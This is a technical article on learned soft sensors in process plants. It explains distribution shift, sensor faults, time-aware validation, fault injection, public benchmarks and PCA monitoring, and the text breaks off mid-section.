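# Distribution shift and sensor failure in learned state estimation for industrial processes

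## What learned estimators do in a plant and how they go wrong

Many industrial processes depend on quantities that a plant cannot measure quickly, such as the composition of the liquid leaving a distillation column or the thickness of a film on a silicon wafer. Ordinary instruments, however, report temperatures, pressures and flows almost continuously. A state estimator is a model or algorithm that infers the slowly measured quantity from these fast readings. Engineers usually train one on past records that contain both the readings and the measured quantity, then run it on the readings alone. Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, trace the idea to work by Weber and Brosilow in 1972 and date the name "soft sensor" to the mid-1980s.

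A learned estimator is reliable to the extent that the plant still resembles the records it was trained on. That resemblance can end because the process changes, an instrument fails, or someone tampers with the readings. All three can produce the same wrong estimate, but they require different repairs.

### Why plants estimate instead of measuring

Plants usually take quality samples once per eight-hour shift or once a day, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024). At the Showa Denko ethylene plant in Oita, Japan, for example, the database stores a gasoline column's readings every hour, but the laboratory measures aromatics (benzene, toluene and similar compounds) only about once a day because the analysis is slow. The aromatics content is one of the constraints on the plant's optimiser. Kano and Ogawa explain in *The State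 of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* that operators without a current value have to keep the column well away from the limit, which reduces efficiency.

An online analyser can take over some of the laboratory's work, but it also needs upkeep. *Data-Based Process Monitoring, Process Control, and Quality Improvement* (Kano and Nakagawa, 2007) reports complaints from 26 Japanese companies about their hardware sensors. Time-consuming maintenance made up 27% of the answers, calibration 21%, ageing 15%, and long dead time or slow response 10%. The paper also gives Mitsubishi Chemical's reasons for using soft sensors. Stabilising quality accounted for 37%, saving feed and utilities 28%, and improving reliability alongside an online analyser 18%.

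In semiconductor manufacturing, soft sensing is called virtual metrology. Factories typically measure only a sample of their wafers, according to *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly at Samsung. A model predicts film thickness, etch depth or line width from the signals of the equipment that processed the wafers.

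Some plants only display the estimate. Others feed it to a controller because inspection results arrive too late to be used for control, an arrangement called inferential control. An error then does more damage because it changes the product as well as the display. If the estimate is 0.5 too high, the controller lowers the true value until the estimate is on target, so the product is 0.5 too low while the display shows no problem. Kano (2023), in *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology*, identifies two consequences of a bad estimate: defective product that nobody notices and needlessly high quality that the plant pays for.

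Engineers check estimates against a reference measurement, which comes from a laboratory or an analyser. If a sample leaves the process at time t and the analysis takes a time Δ, engineers learn the true value y(t), and therefore the error ŷ(t) − y(t) of the estimate ŷ(t), only at t + Δ. With hourly estimates and one laboratory value a day, 23 estimates in 24 are never compared with a reference.

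Reference measurements can also be wrong. Kano and Nakagawa note that a blocked sampling line prevents the analyser from measuring accurately, yet industry tends to blame the soft sensor when the two disagree. Research tests often assume better reference data than plants have. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, each wafer's measured value becomes available as soon as the model has made its prediction, so the results don't reflect laboratory delay.

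### Three kinds of estimator

A soft sensor, in the narrow sense, is a regression model. Cao and colleagues define it by the equation y = f(d, X), where X stands for the easily measured variables, d for unknown noise and y for the quality variable. In use, the noise is unavailable and the model often takes in some past readings, so the working form is

ŷ(t) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−k)).

The simplest f is a weighted sum of the readings. Multiple regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training records. These weights become unstable when the inputs move together, as neighbouring thermometers do, because many different sets of weights then fit almost equally well. Partial least squares (PLS) avoids this by combining the inputs into a few uncorrelated variables that carry information about y, then regressing on those. Neural networks allow f to be nonlinear.

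Two habits in building soft sensors affect how they later fail. According to Lawrence and colleagues, engineers usually delete samples with outliers or missing values before training, so the model is never trained on data from a broken instrument. They also discard readings with no matching laboratory value. If sensors are read hourly and the laboratory reports one value a day, only one row in 24 remains, and a year of operation yields 365 examples.

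Recursive filters are the second kind. A filter carries its last estimate forward instead of starting afresh from the readings. At each step it predicts the new value from a model of the process, g, and works out which reading it ought to see, using a model of the sensor, h. It then moves part of the way towards the actual reading:

prediction: ŷ⁻(t) = g(ŷ(t−1))
innovation: v(t) = x(t) − h(ŷ⁻(t))
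estimate: ŷ(t) = ŷ⁻(t) + K·v(t)

The innovation is the difference between the new reading and the predicted one, and the gain K sets how strongly it corrects the estimate. In the classical Kalman filter, g and h are linear, and K follows from the assumed sizes of the process noise and the sensor noise. A filter with learned parts replaces one or more of g, h and K with a trained model. Lawrence and colleagues classify Kalman filters as knowledge-driven soft sensors. It is useful here to keep the terms "filter" and "soft sensor" separate, because a filter has a memory and a bad reading can stay in the estimate after the sensor has recovered. The memory does not always improve accuracy much. Kano and Nakagawa recount a comparison on a distillation column in which a static regression performed almost as well as a dynamic Kalman filter.

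The third kind uses a neural network to turn a camera image into a physical quantity, such as the position of a part on a conveyor or the level of a liquid. Formally, this is regression again, with pixels as x. But there are thousands or millions of inputs, and no single pixel represents a physical quantity that an engineer could check with a second instrument.

Any of these may become a frozen model, one whose parameters the plant does not change after approving it for use. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that changing the parameters invalidates the certification and may spoil behaviour the plant has already verified. Correcting a biased estimate through new samples, laboratory work and retraining can take hours or days, and in the meantime the estimate is still used for control, alarms and production schedules.

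### Input shift, relation change and hidden shift

The training records are draws from a joint distribution of readings and target, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The first factor describes which readings occur, and the second describes which values of y go with them. Distribution shift is any difference in this joint distribution between training and use.

Input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in p(x) alone. It does harm when the model is accurate only near its training data. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and all the training readings lie near x = 1. A straight line fitted there is close to ŷ = 2x − 1. The line is off by only 0.01 at x = 1.1, but at x = 2 it gives 3 instead of the true value of 4, even though only the operating point has changed.

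Relation change, or concept drift, is a change in p(y | x), so that the same readings now go with a different value of y. The usual cause is a change in an unmeasured variable u that affects y. If y = f(x, u), the model learns how y depends on x at the values of u typical of the training data, and its estimates go wrong when u changes. Kano and Ogawa mention catalysts that lose activity and scale that builds up on equipment. In their gasoline column, one soft sensor's estimates deviated from the laboratory values after a compressor's pressure changed around day 100. Compressor pressure was not among the model's nine inputs.

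Lecture slides from the Funatsu Laboratory picture the decay of a soft sensor as one of three movements of the line that relates a temperature x to a concentration y. For an original line y = ax + b, they come to

shift of y-values: y = ax + b + c
shift of x-values: y = a(x − c) + b
change of slope: y = a′x + b

The first two are harder to tell apart than they look in the drawings. Multiplying out the second gives y = ax + b − ac, which is also a vertical shift. With a single thermometer and a linear model, a thermometer that reads c too high therefore produces the same data as a process whose concentration has fallen by ac.

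Several changes often occur together in real factories. In Samsung's data, Choi and colleagues found that sensor signals crept upward over time and that the target's distribution moved to higher values from month to month. They call the second pattern label shift, a change in p(y). They attribute gradual drift to ageing equipment, and sudden jumps to process adjustments, maintenance and sensor calibration. Their plots of the two patterns are not enough to determine whether the relation between sensors and target changed, because a shift in p(x) also moves p(y) when that relation stays the same. Researchers also use these terms loosely. Choi and colleagues, for example, define covariate shift as a change in p(x), but elsewhere describe covariate drift as something that alters the relation between sensors and target.

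A hidden shift makes the estimate wrong but barely shows in the readings. The term describes what an observer can see, so it doesn't correspond to a single statistical type of shift, though in practice hidden shifts are mostly relation changes. Zong and colleagues built a test around hidden shifts using a 50-metre thickener in Nanjing, a tank in which solids settle out of mining slurry. They trained seven models, from support vector regression to recent sequence networks, to estimate the concentration of solids leaving at the bottom, using only data from normal operation. They then tested the models on visible shifts (a sustained high or low load from upstream), hidden shifts (changed slurry properties, failed dosing of the settling agent) and observation shifts (a biased pressure sensor, a flow meter with the wrong scale, a delayed signal).

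On the paper's scale, the mean absolute error ranged from 0.02 to 0.40 in normal operation, depending on the model. It ranged from 0.06 to 11.2 under visible shift and from 0.05 to 5.3 under observation shift. Under hidden shift, all seven models had errors between 22.8 and 24.4. The size of the error depends on how severe the researchers made the scenarios, so the gap between categories alone proves little. The similar errors of seven quite different models under hidden shift are stronger evidence that a better regression model does not help when the inputs lack the necessary information. The data set derives from a real thickener, but the fault scenarios were probably runs of its digital twin, a simulation of the plant. If so, the results show the problem clearly but are weaker evidence of how often such shifts occur.

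### Sensor faults and deliberate changes

A sensor has a fault when its reading departs from the physical quantity it should measure. Here q(t) is the true temperature, pressure or flow, x(t) is the reading, and t₀ is the time the fault begins.

| Fault | Reading from t₀ onwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x(t) = q(t) + b | A constant offset, for example after a faulty calibration |
| Drift | x(t) = q(t) + r·(t − t₀) | An offset that grows at rate r, common in pH probes |
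| Wrong scale | x(t) = k·q(t), with k ≠ 1 | An error in proportion to the value, as in a badly ranged flow meter |
| Freezing | x(t) = x(t₀) | The last value repeats while the process moves on |
| Noise | x(t) = q(t) + e(t), with e more variable than before | Correct on average, unreliable at any moment |
| Delay | x(t) = q(t − d) | A true value that belongs to an earlier time |
| Loss | no x(t) | A gap, which software may fill with zero or the last value |

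Every row includes ordinary measurement noise, but the formulas omit it except where noise is the fault. Bias and scale error have their full effect on the estimate immediately, but a frozen or delayed sensor causes error only once the process changes.

A biased sensor is a relation change to a statistician who sees only x and y, since the same reading now goes with a different value of y. Engineers distinguish the two because they have to repair or exclude a biased sensor, but correct the model when the process itself has changed. Correcting the model for a biased sensor would hide the bias for a while, then cause a new error when a technician replaced the instrument.

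An adversarial perturbation has the form x(t) = q(t) + δ(t), where a person chooses δ to make the model err. An attacker could cause any fault in the table, for example by imitating bias or replaying old values. Accidental faults arise regardless of the estimator, but an attacker who knows the model can choose the change that moves the estimate most or is hardest to notice.

### What surveys of industry report

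The most concrete picture of soft sensors in service dates from 2009, when a committee of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science sent a questionnaire to its member companies, mainly in chemicals and petroleum refining. Kano and Ogawa published the results. The companies reported 439 soft sensors, of which 331 were used in distillation, 86 in chemical reaction and 20 in polymerisation. Of the models, 293 used multiple regression, 93 used PLS and 6 used other linear regressions, so 392 (89%) were linear. Another 25 were physical models, and three were neural networks, all of them in polymerisation. Of 19 companies that graded their own practice, three applied soft sensors as a standard and five did not use them.

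When asked about problems, the engineers most often named a loss of accuracy from changes in process characteristics (29% of answers), followed by the burden of acquiring data (22%) and building the model (14%). Changed operating conditions received 7%. "Process characteristics" is close to relation change and "operating conditions" to input shift, though the questionnaire did not use the vocabulary of distribution shift. On that reading, engineers complained about relation change four times as often as input shift. This fits the rest of the survey, since a column that must always make the same product stays within a narrow range of inputs. Kano and Ogawa give the same narrow range as the reason linear models suffice.

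Later reviews describe much the same difficulties. In *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) used questionnaire results to identify three practical issues: changes in the process and its operating conditions, differences between individual pieces of equipment, and the reliability of the soft sensor. Ten years later, Kano wrote that fewer plants than one might expect use soft sensors freely, and that doubts about reliability keep many of them from adopting inferential control. He also wrote that most of the neural networks that many Japanese companies adopted in the 1990s disappeared, partly because linear models were good enough and partly because rebuilding a complicated model each time the process changed was a nuisance.

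Lawrence and colleagues reviewed 534 publications on soft sensors from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 414 tested their models on industrial data and 13 reported industrial use. Deep neural networks were the largest group, with 87 publications but no reported use. Support vector machines had four reported uses and PLS had three. The reviewers concede that companies have little reason to publish what works, so the true number in service must be higher. Still, performing well on a plant's stored data is a much easier test than running for a year in its control room. Fewer than a third of the soft sensors in the review could adapt to new samples.

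The most recent reviewers still consider the problem unsolved. Cao and colleagues point out that many models assume data will have the same distribution in use as in training, which is often untrue in plants. In the neighbouring field of equipment maintenance, *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) lists drift, the need for calibration and poor transfer between operating regimes as the main limits of virtual sensing. Because these reviews rely on reviewers' judgements and counts of papers, the 2009 figures remain stronger evidence of what plants actually ran, although they cover only one country and were reported by the companies themselves.

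### Three thermometers, three causes

A small example makes it possible to compare the causes with exact numbers. Take a distillation column that separates two liquids. At a fixed pressure, the boiling temperature of such a mixture depends on its composition, so the plant can convert each temperature directly to the composition scale. Let y be the composition, measured from its usual value and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Three thermometers each report

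xᵢ = y + eᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3,

where the errors eᵢ are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate is the average of the three, ŷ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3.

A regression trained on many such records would produce nearly the same formula, with a weight of 0.329 for each thermometer instead of 0.333. The smaller weights pull the estimate slightly towards the mean to allow for the noise. In normal operation the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√3, or about 0.12, so an error of 0.5 is more than four standard deviations.

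Now let the estimate be 0.5 too high, for any one of three reasons.

Cause A is a sensor fault. Thermometer 1 develops a bias of +1.5, which raises the average by 0.5.

Cause B is a change in the relation between temperature and composition. A new feed contains a third component that affects the boiling temperature, so the true composition is now 0.5 lower than before at the same temperatures. All three thermometers work properly.

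Cause C is an adversarial perturbation. Someone with access to the data network adds 0.5 to all three readings.

With the random errors left out, and as long as nobody acts on the estimate, a typical moment looks like this:

| Situation | True composition | Readings | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A: biased thermometer | 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| B: new feed | −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
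| C: altered readings | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

In A, the thermometer readings are inconsistent with one another. The squared prediction error (SPE), which is the squared distance between a set of readings and its reconstruction by a model of normal operation, is meant to detect this kind of discrepancy. B is a completely hidden shift, with the same readings as on a normal day. The readings in C are the same as those a healthy column would give at a composition of 0.5.

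Inferential control makes B and C even harder to tell apart. If a controller holds the estimate at 0, the true composition settles at −0.5 in all three cases. In A, the readings become 1.0, −0.5 and −0.5, so they still contradict each other. In B and C, all three readings are 0, so no calculation on them can distinguish the new feed from the intruder, or either of them from normal operation.

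## Testing an estimator against shifts and faults before it is used

An engineer can use stored records to test how well an estimator works with a new feed or a failed thermometer before either harms the product. The engineer splits the records so that the test data are really new to the model, keeps whole operating regimes out of training, adds artificial faults to the readings, and reports the error for each condition separately.

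### Splitting records by time or campaign

The usual way to test a regression model is to set aside a random fifth of the records and train on the rest. This works when the records are independent, but sensor records are autocorrelated. A column's temperature a minute from now will be close to its temperature now, so a random split puts nearly identical records in both the training and test sets.

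A short calculation shows how much this gives away. Let the target y have a standard deviation σ, and let records k steps apart have a correlation of φᵏ. Now take an "estimator" that knows nothing about the process and simply copies y from a training record k steps away. Its mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − φᵏ). The usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of y),

which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for a model that always gives the average, and negative for anything worse. For the copying estimator it comes to

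R² = 2φᵏ − 1.

With φ = 0.99, copying the value from the next record scores 0.98, while copying it from 100 records away scores −0.27. In a random 80:20 split, 96% of test records (1 − 0.2²) have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A flexible model can match a test record to that neighbour without the time stamp, because slowly changing readings can identify it.

Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, compared random and chronological splits of data from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. The data have the same form as a factory's, with 3.88 million steady-state records taken once a second. With a random split, two models built from many decision trees, Random Forest and XGBoost, estimated fuel consumption with an R² of 0.99 and 0.98. When they were trained on the earliest 80% of the records and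 tested on the last 20%, their R² fell to −0.36 and −0.10. The R² of ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Repeating the random split ten times changed each model's typical error by less than 0.08 litres an hour, so repetition does not reveal how poorly the tree models perform on later data.

A random split can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong model. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) estimates ocean conditions with neural networks and with a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the most similar past states. When test days were chosen at random, each was within a day or two of a training day, and the networks had roughly half the temperature error of the neighbour method. On test days 61 to 120 days away from the training data, the neighbour method was slightly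 better, with an error of 7.40% against 8.08%.

Part of the drop in score under a chronological split may be real distribution shift, because the later records come from a different season. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), a paper on combining biased environmental sensors, uses a design that helps to separate this shift from leakage. It divides the year into seven-day blocks and assigns whole blocks to training or testing. It leaves 36 hours unused between blocks, the shortest delay at which the model's errors no longer correlate noticeably. This removes most of the leakage while letting the model train on every season. An engineer who tests an estimator on random, blocked and chronological splits can attribute the drop from random to blocked scores mainly to leakage, and the further drop to chronological scores mainly to changing conditions.

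Splitting the data by campaign is sometimes better than splitting it by date. Many plants run in campaigns, continuous periods on one product or one charge of catalyst, and holding out one campaign at a time shows how the model might do on the next. In a batch process, each batch should go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

A split by date can still leak information. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, lists several ways this happens: time windows that overlap the boundary, scaling computed from the whole record, and thresholds calibrated on the test data. Overlapping windows matter for any soft sensor that takes past readings as inputs. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) prevents the overlap by cutting the raw record into separate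 chunks before forming windows. To avoid a further leak in soft sensors that take earlier laboratory values as inputs, the test must supply only values that the laboratory would have delivered by the time of each estimate.

Autocorrelation also makes a long test record less informative than it looks. If the errors themselves have φ = 0.99, n records give about as much information about the average error as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent records, or n/199. Chittamuru and colleagues therefore divided their test period into 100 consecutive blocks and compared the models on block averages. Their results also show that R² can mislead on short periods. When they trained and tested within each of three separate blocks, Ridge's average R² was −12.23, although the errors in litres an hour were often lower than under the other schemes. In a steady period y hardly varies, so even a small error is large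 relative to the variance of y. Reporting errors in the units of the measured quantity avoids this problem.

### Injecting sensor faults

The engineer next takes test records with reliable reference measurements and alters only one sensor's readings. Because the true value stays the same, any added error comes from the fault. In a linear estimator that gives sensor i the weight wᵢ, changing its reading from the healthy value xᵢ to x′ᵢ adds an error of wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ).

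| Fault in sensor i | Size to vary | Change in a linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Offset b | wᵢ·b |
| Drift | Rate r and duration | wᵢ·r·(t − t₀) |
| Wrong scale | Factor k | wᵢ·(k − 1)·xᵢ(t) |
| Freezing | Duration | wᵢ·(xᵢ(t₀) − xᵢ(t)) |
| Noise | Added standard deviation s | Random, with a spread of s times the size of wᵢ |
| Delay | Time d | wᵢ·(xᵢ(t − d) − xᵢ(t)) |
| Loss | Duration and fill-in value c | wᵢ·(c − xᵢ(t)) |

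If a linear estimator gives sensor i the weight wᵢ, and the plant can tolerate an added error E in the estimate, it can accept a bias of at most E/|wᵢ| in that sensor. Nonlinear models have no such simple rule, because the effect of a bias can depend on the operating point and may stay small until the bias reaches a certain size, then jump. The engineer therefore has to try several sizes of each fault, starting at many different moments.

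*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of fault sizes to test. Its benchmark tests forecasts instead of soft sensors, but the faults enter the inputs in the same way. Drift reaches 0.75 times a sensor's standard deviation, added noise 1 times and single spikes 7.5 times. A sensor's swings can shrink to a quarter of their original size, its reading can freeze for the whole input window, and gaps can cover half of that window. Other faults stretch or compress the time axis. An earlier framework, *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann and Boschmann, 2025), simulated disturbances such as drift, noise and irregular sampling. The upper limits in the newer benchmark are meant for comparing data sets and aren't based on how often faults occur in the field. A plant with good maintenance records should take its fault sizes from those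 records instead.

Altering stored readings to imitate a sensor fault leaves out the controller's response when the sensor is part of a control loop. If a controller holds a thermometer's reading at 80 °C and the thermometer develops a bias of +2 °C, the reading soon returns to 80 while the true temperature settles at 78. An engineer who adds 2 °C to the old record instead gets a reading of 82 with the process still at 80, which the real fault would produce only briefly. Windmann and colleagues exclude such closed-loop effects from their benchmark. Testing them requires a simulator or a careful trial on the plant.

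### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

Fault injection would be unnecessary if a model that is accurate on normal data were also safe with a faulty sensor. A small example shows why it need not be. Two thermometers measure the same quantity y, which has a standard deviation of 1. Their random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01. Compare two estimators:

A: ŷ = x₁
B: ŷ = 5x₁ − 4x₂

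In normal operation the thermometers agree and both estimators follow y closely. The standard deviation of the error is 0.01 for A and √(5² + 4²) × 0.01, or 0.064, for B. Their R² values are 0.9999 and 0.996. If thermometer 1 develops a bias b, A shifts by b and B by 5b, so a bias of 0.5 causes errors of 0.5 and 2.5. The same bias in thermometer 2 has no effect on A but shifts B by −4b.

If the thermometers had no random error, A, B and 500x₁ − 499x₂ would give identical estimates on every normal record, so testing on normal data could not distinguish them. With some random error, accuracy limits sensitivity, but only loosely. An independent sensor error with standard deviation σ makes the estimator's typical error ε at least |wᵢ|σ, so |wᵢ| can be no larger than ε/σ. For ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, that still allows a weight of 10.

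Ordinary regression can produce weights like those of B, because its weights are unstable when inputs move together. Ridge regression would tend towards ½x₁ + ½x₂, so a bias in either thermometer would shift the estimate by only half that bias.

Windmann and colleagues also found, using real data with injected faults, that the most accurate model in normal conditions was not always the least sensitive to faults. On a wind turbine's records, a convolutional network and a linear model slightly beat a recurrent network in normal conditions, but the recurrent network had the lowest error when each model faced its own worst fault. On road traffic data, the model with the smallest normal error had the second-largest relative increase in error under faults. Reversible instance normalisation, which rescales each input window, reduced the normal error on two of the four data sets but increased the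 average worst-fault error on all four.

### Holding out regimes and reporting each failure

Injected faults leave the process unchanged. To test how the model handles process changes, the engineer removes every record of one operating regime from training, such as a product grade, a feed source or a control mode, and tests the model on that regime alone. The engineer then trains a second model with part of the regime included and tests it on the rest. If the second model does well, the readings contain the necessary information and more varied training data should help. If both models do badly, some unmeasured variable is probably responsible.

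A soft sensor at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava estimated a boiling-point measure of the purity of hydrogenated gas oil from a single pressure-compensated temperature. It had long satisfied the operators, but *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) reports that its estimates deviated significantly from the laboratory's after operating conditions and feedstock changed, and that the managers were unsure why. Withholding one feedstock at a time might have revealed the weakness earlier, provided the records contained more than one. An engineer can only hold out conditions that the plant has already experienced.

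A single average error over all tests would hide most of the information in them. An estimator with an error of 0.1 for 99% of the time and 5 for the remaining 1% has an average error of only 0.149. It is better to report the results in a table with a row for each fault and each regime, giving the typical error, the largest error and its direction, and to state the smallest fault that pushes the estimate out of tolerance.

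Comparing models by how much a fault multiplies their error can also mislead, because a model that is already inaccurate has less accuracy to lose. Windmann and colleagues divide the squared error under a fault by the squared error in normal conditions, but they report both errors alongside the ratio. Their results for Chronos-2, a large forecasting model that users apply without further training, show why this is useful. On two data sets its ratio was the second lowest of seven models, but its normal error was no better than that of a method that repeats the last value.

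### Seven models on a thickener and a penicillin process

The thickener experiment by Zong and colleagues, described earlier, follows much of this procedure. Each model estimated the underflow concentration every minute from the feed flow, two pressures and two indicators of the operating phase. The training data came from six normal scenarios with small variations in feed, and each run lasted 300 minutes. The tests included another normal scenario, two visible shifts, seven hidden shifts and three sensor faults. The researchers wanted to evaluate ROAM, a method for correcting frozen models, but they also published the errors of the uncorrected models.

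| Model | Normal | Visible shift | Sensor fault | Hidden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.188 | 11.183 | 5.255 | 24.219 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 23.128 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.027 | 0.672 | 2.341 | 22.957 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.036 | 0.968 | 2.907 | 23.014 |
| Transformer (attention network) | 0.057 | 3.890 | 2.502 | 22.977 |
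| Informer (attention network) | 0.400 | 0.837 | 1.824 | 24.398 |
| Mamba (state-space network) | 0.019 | 7.316 | 3.400 | 22.842 |

The figures are mean absolute errors in the paper's units. Mamba was the most accurate model on normal runs but the second worst under both visible shifts and sensor faults. Informer was the least accurate on normal runs, but only XGBoost was more accurate with faulty sensors. The ranking is weak evidence of how the models compare, since all of them ran with common settings and without individual tuning.

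The seven models have nearly equal errors under hidden shift because they learned almost the same relation from normal runs. They all keep giving almost the same estimates, so the error is roughly the distance the true concentration has moved. The average over seven scenarios probably hides large differences between scenarios. The root mean squared error was 1.7 to 1.8 times the mean absolute error, whereas normally distributed errors would give a ratio of about 1.25, so a few scenarios or periods seem to account for much of the total error.

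Zong and colleagues don't label each scenario as recorded or simulated, but the digital twin probably produced the fault scenarios and may have produced the normal runs as well. Calculated from the published scores, the standard deviation of the concentration in the normal test was about 13 units. Mamba's root mean squared error was 0.023, less than 0.2% of that. Measurements of real slurry would normally contain more noise than this, so the experiment is best treated as a test on simulated data modelled on a real plant.

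Under sensor faults, XGBoost's error was about a hundredth of support vector regression's. Zong and colleagues attribute XGBoost's performance to a shift signal already in the input features, but all seven models received the same inputs, so this can't be the full explanation. A tree model compares readings with thresholds and adds up fixed values, so a bias that crosses no threshold doesn't change the estimate, and even a very large bias has a bounded effect. But XGBoost was so accurate on normal runs that it must have divided its important inputs finely, and a sizeable bias in one of those would have crossed many thresholds. More likely, XGBoost relied mainly on readings that the three faults didn't affect, or the faults were small. Ranking the inputs XGBoost used and testing it at several fault sizes would show which explanation is right.

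Tree models can't extrapolate far beyond the target values in their training data, so the tree model's low error under visible shifts probably means that the high and low loads kept the concentration close to its usual range.

In the penicillin test, faults raised the errors of all the models, including XGBoost, which is tree-based. The researchers trained the same seven model types on 29 simulated batches that followed a standard recipe, with 23 process variables as inputs. In ten faulty batches, with problems in feeding, cooling, aeration or pH measurement, the models' errors ranged from 2.1 to 3.8, or two to three and a half times their normal errors. XGBoost had the third-highest error, at 3.2. On batches under operator control, a regime held out from training, the LSTM's error rose from 0.87 to 2.44, while the GRU's stayed at 0.93. This difference may be partly chance, because there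 were only two such batches and one normal test batch.

### What the public test beds contain

Researchers test most new methods on a few public data sets and simulators, which differ in what they can reveal.

| Test bed | Contents | Length | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements, 12 manipulated variables and 20 preset disturbances | As long as the user runs it | Ageing instruments, laboratory mistakes |
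| IndPenSim | Simulated industrial-scale penicillin batches under recipe, operator and advanced control, some with faults | Whole batches | Behaviour outside the simulator's equations |
| Debutanizer | Seven readings from a refinery column; the target is butane in the bottom product | 2,394 records, about 10 days | Seasons, maintenance, labelled faults |
| Sulfur recovery unit | Five gas and air flows; the targets are hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide in the tail gas | 10,080 records, probably one week | Seasons, maintenance, labelled faults |

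In a simulator, the true value is always known, and a faulty sensor can affect the controllers as it would in a plant. However, the named disturbances in the Tennessee Eastman simulator are sticking valves and process changes, such as a new feed composition or slower reaction kinetics, so a user who wants to test a biased thermometer has to add that fault. Success in simulation is weak evidence that an estimator will handle faults the simulator's designers did not foresee. *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring*, a 2025 review, criticises the field's overreliance on Tennessee Eastman and notes that reports of practical applications remain scarce.

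The other two test beds are real records from a debutanizer and a sulfur recovery unit. According to *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024), both units need soft sensors because the refinery measures the debutanizer's butane only after a later column, which causes a long delay, and the gases in the sulfur recovery unit damage the analysers. According to *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019), the two records come from linked plants, so good results on both are not fully independent confirmation.

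Their short length is a more serious limit. *Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Temporal Data Analytics* (2024) gives the debutanizer's sampling interval as six minutes and trains on the first 1,500 records, which leaves 6.25 days of data for training and 3.7 days for testing. The test data come after the training data, but they cover too little time to show how accurate a model remains through months of fouling or on a winter feed. The sulfur recovery unit has 10,080 records, the number of minutes in a week, which suggests one reading a minute for seven days.

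The debutanizer also illustrates the leak through laboratory values. Its butane measurement arrives about 45 minutes late, so with six-minute sampling the newest value a soft sensor has is eight records old. *Semi-supervised Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2022) notes that many studies still include earlier butane values among the inputs, and *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) does so too. A model that receives the value from one record ago can score well by repeating it, but no operator would have that value in time.

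The papers disagree even about where one instrument is and what another measures. *Slack More, Predict Better* places the debutanizer's tray thermometer on the ninth tray, while the other two papers place it on the sixth. *Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks* describes the seventh input as a pressure, whereas the others call it a temperature. The label doesn't affect a regression model, but an engineer needs to know which instrument produced the reading to inject a realistic fault.

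## Detecting faults and shifts from the sensor readings alone

Unlike reference measurements, sensor readings arrive continuously, and many are redundant. For example, three thermometers in one column should rise and fall together, and the flow through a valve should match how far the valve is open. A monitor learns such relations from records of normal operation and raises an alarm when new readings break them. It needs no laboratory values, but it can detect only changes that show in the readings.

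### Principal component analysis, SPE and T-squared

Most plants that monitor many sensors together start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the readings vary most. *Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis* (Melo, Câmara and Pinto, 2024) dates the wide adoption of such methods to the late 1980s, when computers became accessible.

The engineer first collects records from normal operation, subtracts each sensor's mean and usually divides by its standard deviation. The eigenvectors of the readings' covariance matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its component. The engineer keeps the first few components, often enough to cover 90% of the total variance, as the columns of a matrix P. For each new set of readings x, the monitor computes

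scores: t = Pᵀx
reconstruction: x̂ = Pt
SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²
T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

SPE rises when the relationships between the readings differ from those in training. Hotelling's T-squared (T²) rises when those relationships still hold but the readings are unusually far from their average, as they might be at a very high load.

For the three thermometers described earlier, each reading has a variance of 1.04 and each pair a covariance of 1. The first component is (1, 1, 1)/√3, with an eigenvalue of 3.04, and the other two eigenvalues are 0.04. Keeping one component covers 97% of the variance. The reconstruction then replaces every reading with the average of the three, so

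SPE = (x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + (x₃ − x̄)²
T² = 3x̄²/3.04.

### Setting the limits

In normal operation, this SPE is 0.04 times a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom. The 99% point of that chi-squared distribution is 9.21, so the SPE limit is 0.04 × 9.21 = 0.37. With a large training set, the 99% limit for T² is 6.63, which T² reaches when the average reading is about ±2.6.

Real plants have many discarded components with unequal eigenvalues. Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation, which Melo and colleagues list among the most common limits, covers that case:

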